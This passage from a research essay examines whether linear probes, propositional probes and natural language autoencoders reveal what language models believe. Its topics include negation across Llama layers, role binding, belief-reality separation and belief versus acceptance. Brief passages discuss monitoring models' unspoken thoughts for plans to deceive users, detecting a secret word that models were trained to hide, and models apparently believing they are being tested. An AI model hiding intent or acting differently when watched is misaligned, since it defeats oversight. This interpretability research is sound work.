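Poulis and colleagues traced the failure with negation through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They classified true statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes did well on both affirmative and negated statements.

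A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a layer has two numbers for each statement. The first, *g*, is positive if the whole statement is true. The second, *a*, is positive if the city belongs with the country, whether or not the statement contains "not". In affirmative statements, *g* and *a* always have the same sign, so a probe will use both and give more weight to the larger one. If *a* is twice as large as *g*, the score might be *g* + 2*a*:

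| Statement | Truth | *g* | *a* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | False | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 2 | 3 |

If *g* were twice as large as *a*, the score would be 2*g* + *a*, and all four statements would come out right.

The real model shifts from one case to the other across its layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation, like *a*, explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and a general direction, like *g*, explained about 10 per cent. At layer 12 they explained about 33 per cent each, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth along two directions. Poulis and colleagues think that layer is only halfway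 through the model's processing.

The truth directions also depended on the task. Probes could read the truth of simple facts in early layers, but they could read the truth of sums, or of statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, only in much later layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could make a probe trained on one factual task work better on another. These results count against a strong form of uniformity, in which one direction at one layer marks truth for every sentence, but they are compatible with a weaker form, in which the mark appears at a later layer when a sentence is harder to evaluate.

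### Relabelling statements that are neither true nor false

A good mark of truth should also be stable. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 21 open models, using statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were about fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

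In one experiment, the researchers labelled some of these statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The typical loss was under 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical uses of drugs and 8 per cent for definitions of words. In the other experiment, they put 100 of the statements at the start of a prompt and asked the model whether a real truth was true, false or neither. The effect was much larger. After a list of made-up cities, the typical model stopped answering "true" for 51 or 53 per cent of the truths about real cities that it had previously called true, depending on how the researchers built the names. After a list of fictional cities, it did so for 27 per cent.

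The two experiments measure different things, although Dies and colleagues present them as tests of the same change in assumptions. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model's activations. The small losses show that a probe can group invented statements with true ones and still recognise nearly all the true ones. The prompt does change the activations, but after reading 100 statements about nonexistent cities, a model may reasonably infer that it should discuss an invented world. It could then answer "neither" about Surat and India while still believing that Surat is in India.

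Researchers could connect the two by applying the original probe to the activations that the long prompt produces. There is some evidence that its outputs would change. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the outputs of such probes can depend on the sentences that come before the statement. A truth direction may therefore reflect what follows from the text so far, and not only what the model accepts regardless of the text.

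### Which proposition is marked as true?

Even a perfect truth probe would not identify the content that the model takes to be true. The probe may give "Lead is poisonous" and "Lead is toxic" the same score of 0.98, but it may also give "Cats purr" that score. The equal scores show that the model marks all three sentences as true, but they don't show that the first two have the same content.

The early layers of Llama show how easily we can attach the mark to the wrong proposition. On the Russellian theory, the proposition that Paris is not in Australia contains the proposition that Paris is in Australia, together with negation. If a layer has processed only the contained proposition and marked it as false, the mark is correct, and we would be wrong to apply it to the whole sentence. The layer might instead register only that "Paris" and "Australia" rarely appear together, which would produce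 the same probe scores.

To find out which proposition a state represents, researchers have to read its parts and how they fit together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, do this for short texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method has three steps:

1. Small probes look at the activations for each word and identify names, occupations and so on.
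2. A comparison within one part of the activations, the binding subspace, shows which words belong together. "Greg" is close to "nurse" there, and "Laura" to "physicist".
3. The program combines the matching words into propositions, here WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the researchers rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. This is better evidence of shared content than matching truth scores, because the probes recover who does what from very different wordings. It also extends Ahmad and colleagues' work on Arabic and English activations, which concerned only whether claims were true. The probes were sometimes right when the model's answers were wrong, for example because the model relied on gender stereotypes. So the model had represented the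 text correctly but hadn't used that representation in its answer.

These probes can't determine how fine-grained the model's contents are, because researchers choose the categories in advance. If the list of occupations contains "nurse" but not "midwife", the probes can't identify anyone as a midwife. If a story calls one man both "Greg" and "Mr Hall", whether we get one proposition or two depends partly on whether the list treats these as names for one person. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of probes on the Othello network, whose results differed greatly depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or relative to whose turn it was. "Black has the corner" and "I have the corner" can describe the same position, but as with Perry and the torn sack of sugar, a player may represent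 it in only one of these ways.

The relation in the decoded proposition may also come partly from the researchers. According to *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, models tag characters, objects and states as the first or second of their kind in the text, and later use these tags to find which ones go together. Such a tag would connect Greg to the first occupation in the text, but it wouldn't indicate whether Greg is a nurse or is married to one.

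Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested more directly whether activations show who did what to whom. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either could treat the other and either could be named first. Some sentences were active and some passive, so a probe couldn't succeed by always picking the person named first. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a probe on the full activations at the end of the sentence identified the roles correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

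Dawlah and colleagues then looked only at the "workspace", a small part of the activations made up of directions that each tend to make the model say a particular word. A probe restricted to the workspace identified the roles only 57 to 59 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a probe restricted to a random part of the activations of the same size. Some researchers have proposed monitoring models' unspoken thoughts by reading the words in this workspace, but a monitor that only lists these words could fail to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

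The 98 per cent figure is also limited because it comes from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on some pairs and tested it on another, it did worse than chance at the end of the sentence, which they attribute to the set-up of the test. At the word for the person in question, it was right 59 to 64 per cent of the time. The activations clearly differ between a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor, but it is much less clear that they contain a single representation of being the one who acts that applies to both doctors and drivers.

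A proposition must also be separable from the attitude toward it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. Steele and colleagues found one part of the activations that holds the colour and another that selects whether the answer is about Anna's belief or about reality. They used the colour part identified from questions about belief to change answers about reality, and vice versa. They report that the answers moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way in three models, compared with 3 per cent in a control test. The models thus seem to represent "blue" in the same way whether it is what Anna believes or what is true. This concerns Anna's belief, not the model's own, but it shows that a model can use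 one representation of a content in two roles.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can have a language model describe activations in its own words, without choosing categories in advance. Some methods insert an activation into a model's processing as if it were a word and ask the model to describe it. Others train a separate decoder, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a decoder that takes activations together with a question about them. The person asking therefore helps to decide how fine-grained the answer is, since "Is this about a planet?" and "Is this about Hesperus?" call for different levels of detail.

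A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short English text. The second, *R*, reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

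‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

The finished systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. At 70 per cent, the error is 30 per cent of what it would be if *R* always predicted the average activation.

A low error doesn't require the text to mean what the activation means. Take any rule *s* that swaps texts in pairs, such as exchanging "lead" and "copper" throughout. If *V* applies the rule to everything it writes, and *R* undoes it before reading, then

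*R*(*s*(*s*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

and the error is exactly the same. The same trick produced the rival interpretations of "Lead is poisonous".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require any connection in meaning. To keep the texts readable, they first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they penalize *V* for drifting far from that style. The descriptions therefore start out as detailed as a summary of the text, and become more or less detailed where that helps *R*.

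Neither influence makes the output draw the same distinctions between contents as the model does. If "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" leave different traces in the activations, *V* can reduce the error by printing the right name, even if the model treats the two sentences as equivalent. Conversely, if the difference between a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, a decoder that already misses 30 per cent could get this difference wrong with little increase in its error. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing such decoders on the roles in their sentences.

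Some states may not match any one sentence. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse's map-like representation of places, whose content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure. A map that shows a station north of a river also shows the river south of the station. If a model has a state like this, a decoder must choose one of these two descriptions, and its choice would reflect English rather than the state.

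The descriptions are also least reliable in their most specific details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the decoder may correctly mention the dynasty but name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes, which works well for identifying the topic a model is representing. But two propositions often differ only in a detail, such as which king ruled or who treated whom.

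Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence of this from a similar decoder. The decoder's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

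A decoder may also restate the text that the model is reading instead of describing the model's state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this harder by testing decoders on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. If the decoder names the word, it can't have copied it from the conversation, though it might have guessed it from the hints.

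Changing the state gives better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the decoder's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse, ran both versions through *R*, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word that fit the change, such as "mouse" or "house". This shows that the state affects what the model writes.

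Finding one internal state behind different wordings doesn't settle what attitude the state involves, as Šekrst and Geld point out about a similar experiment. Researchers changed a description from saying that the model would be rewarded for even numbers to saying that it would be penalised for them, and the model's choices changed. The new activations might have given the model a belief about the rewards, or they might have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. The same problem arises when a decoder indicates that a model believes it is being tested. The state may represent only that the prompt looks artificial, and that representation would also weaken when researchers make the prompt more realistic.

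### Do different models share such states?

Activations from different models can't be compared number by number. The models may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if they don't, the first coordinate in one has no special connection to the first in the other. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran the same neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and fitted a linear map from each model's activations to those of each other model. A probe for model A can then score an activation *h* from model B by translating it first:

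score = *w* · (*Mh* + *b*),

where *w* is A's probe, and *M* and *b* make up the map from B to A. Nobody told the maps which sentences were true.

The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if chance is 0.50, B's own probe scores 0.85 and the probe from A scores 0.80, the probe from A keeps 0.30/0.35, or about 86 per cent. Directions for changing a model's behaviour kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The models seem to separate true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, in similar ways.

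This similarity isn't sufficient for shared content. Suppose one model represents what is true, and another represents what well-informed people write. If the test sentences include no cases where well-informed people are wrong, a linear map could match the models' activations perfectly, even though the models would differ on those cases. The twin models on Earth and Twin Earth are a more extreme example, since their activations are identical but their wide contents differ.

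Similar geometry isn't necessary for shared beliefs either. A street map and a list of written directions can both represent that the station is north of the river, although they have almost no structure in common. If shared beliefs required similar geometry, Ann could share a belief with a model only if her brain resembled its activations. And if a linear map fails to translate between two sets of representations, a more complicated map might still work.

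However, a more flexible translation can make different states look the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* mentions a proposal for one decoder shared by several families of models, with a separate adapter for each model. If the decoder described two models' activations in the same sentence, the models might have the same content, or an adapter might have learned to produce that sentence from a quite different state. The match would be better evidence of shared content if the adapters were simpler.

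### Belief or acceptance?

Ann thinks that the pipes in her new flat are probably copper, but she makes up a baby's formula with bottled water, as if she were sure they were lead. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's terms, Ann accepts that the pipes are lead, because she relies on that proposition in deciding what to do, but she doesn't believe it. What we accept can vary from one situation to the next because it depends on what is at stake, whereas our beliefs should vary with our evidence.

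Friedman and Duede object that current probes can't tell belief from acceptance. A state of acceptance can also guide a model's output, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief. They also don't see how probes could detect fragmented beliefs. They conclude that researchers should start from behaviour observed in many settings, with different evidence and stakes.

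The distinction predicts a difference that researchers could look for:

| Change to the situation | If the state is a belief | If the state is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise but the evidence stays the same | It should stay the same | It may change |
| The evidence improves but the stakes stay the same | It should change | It may change |

They could look for it in a model's activations as well as in its behaviour. But any sentence that raises the stakes also changes the text the model reads, and that alone may change a probe's output. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself.

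As Wilder pointed out, the same behaviour fits many different sets of beliefs and preferences, which is a problem if we start from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models, partly because these systems did little except produce text. That reason is weaker now that many models work as agents with tools and leave long records of what they do. But even a long record fits more than one propositional content. If Ann's chatbot always recommends bottled water for the baby, we may conclude from the varying stakes that it only accepts that the pipes are unsafe. We still can't tell whether the content it accepts is that the lead pipes are unsafe or that the pipes the landlord never replaced are unsafe.

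Reading activations can help with the second question, since Feng and colleagues' probes can distinguish some contents that would fit the same advice. Steele and colleagues' results suggest that a probe for the attitude might also be possible, because their models used one part of the activations for a colour and another for whether it was Anna's belief or the truth. But to train a probe that separates believing from accepting, researchers would first need examples in which they knew that a model accepted something without believing it. For now, they would have to find them by watching what the model does when the stakes change.
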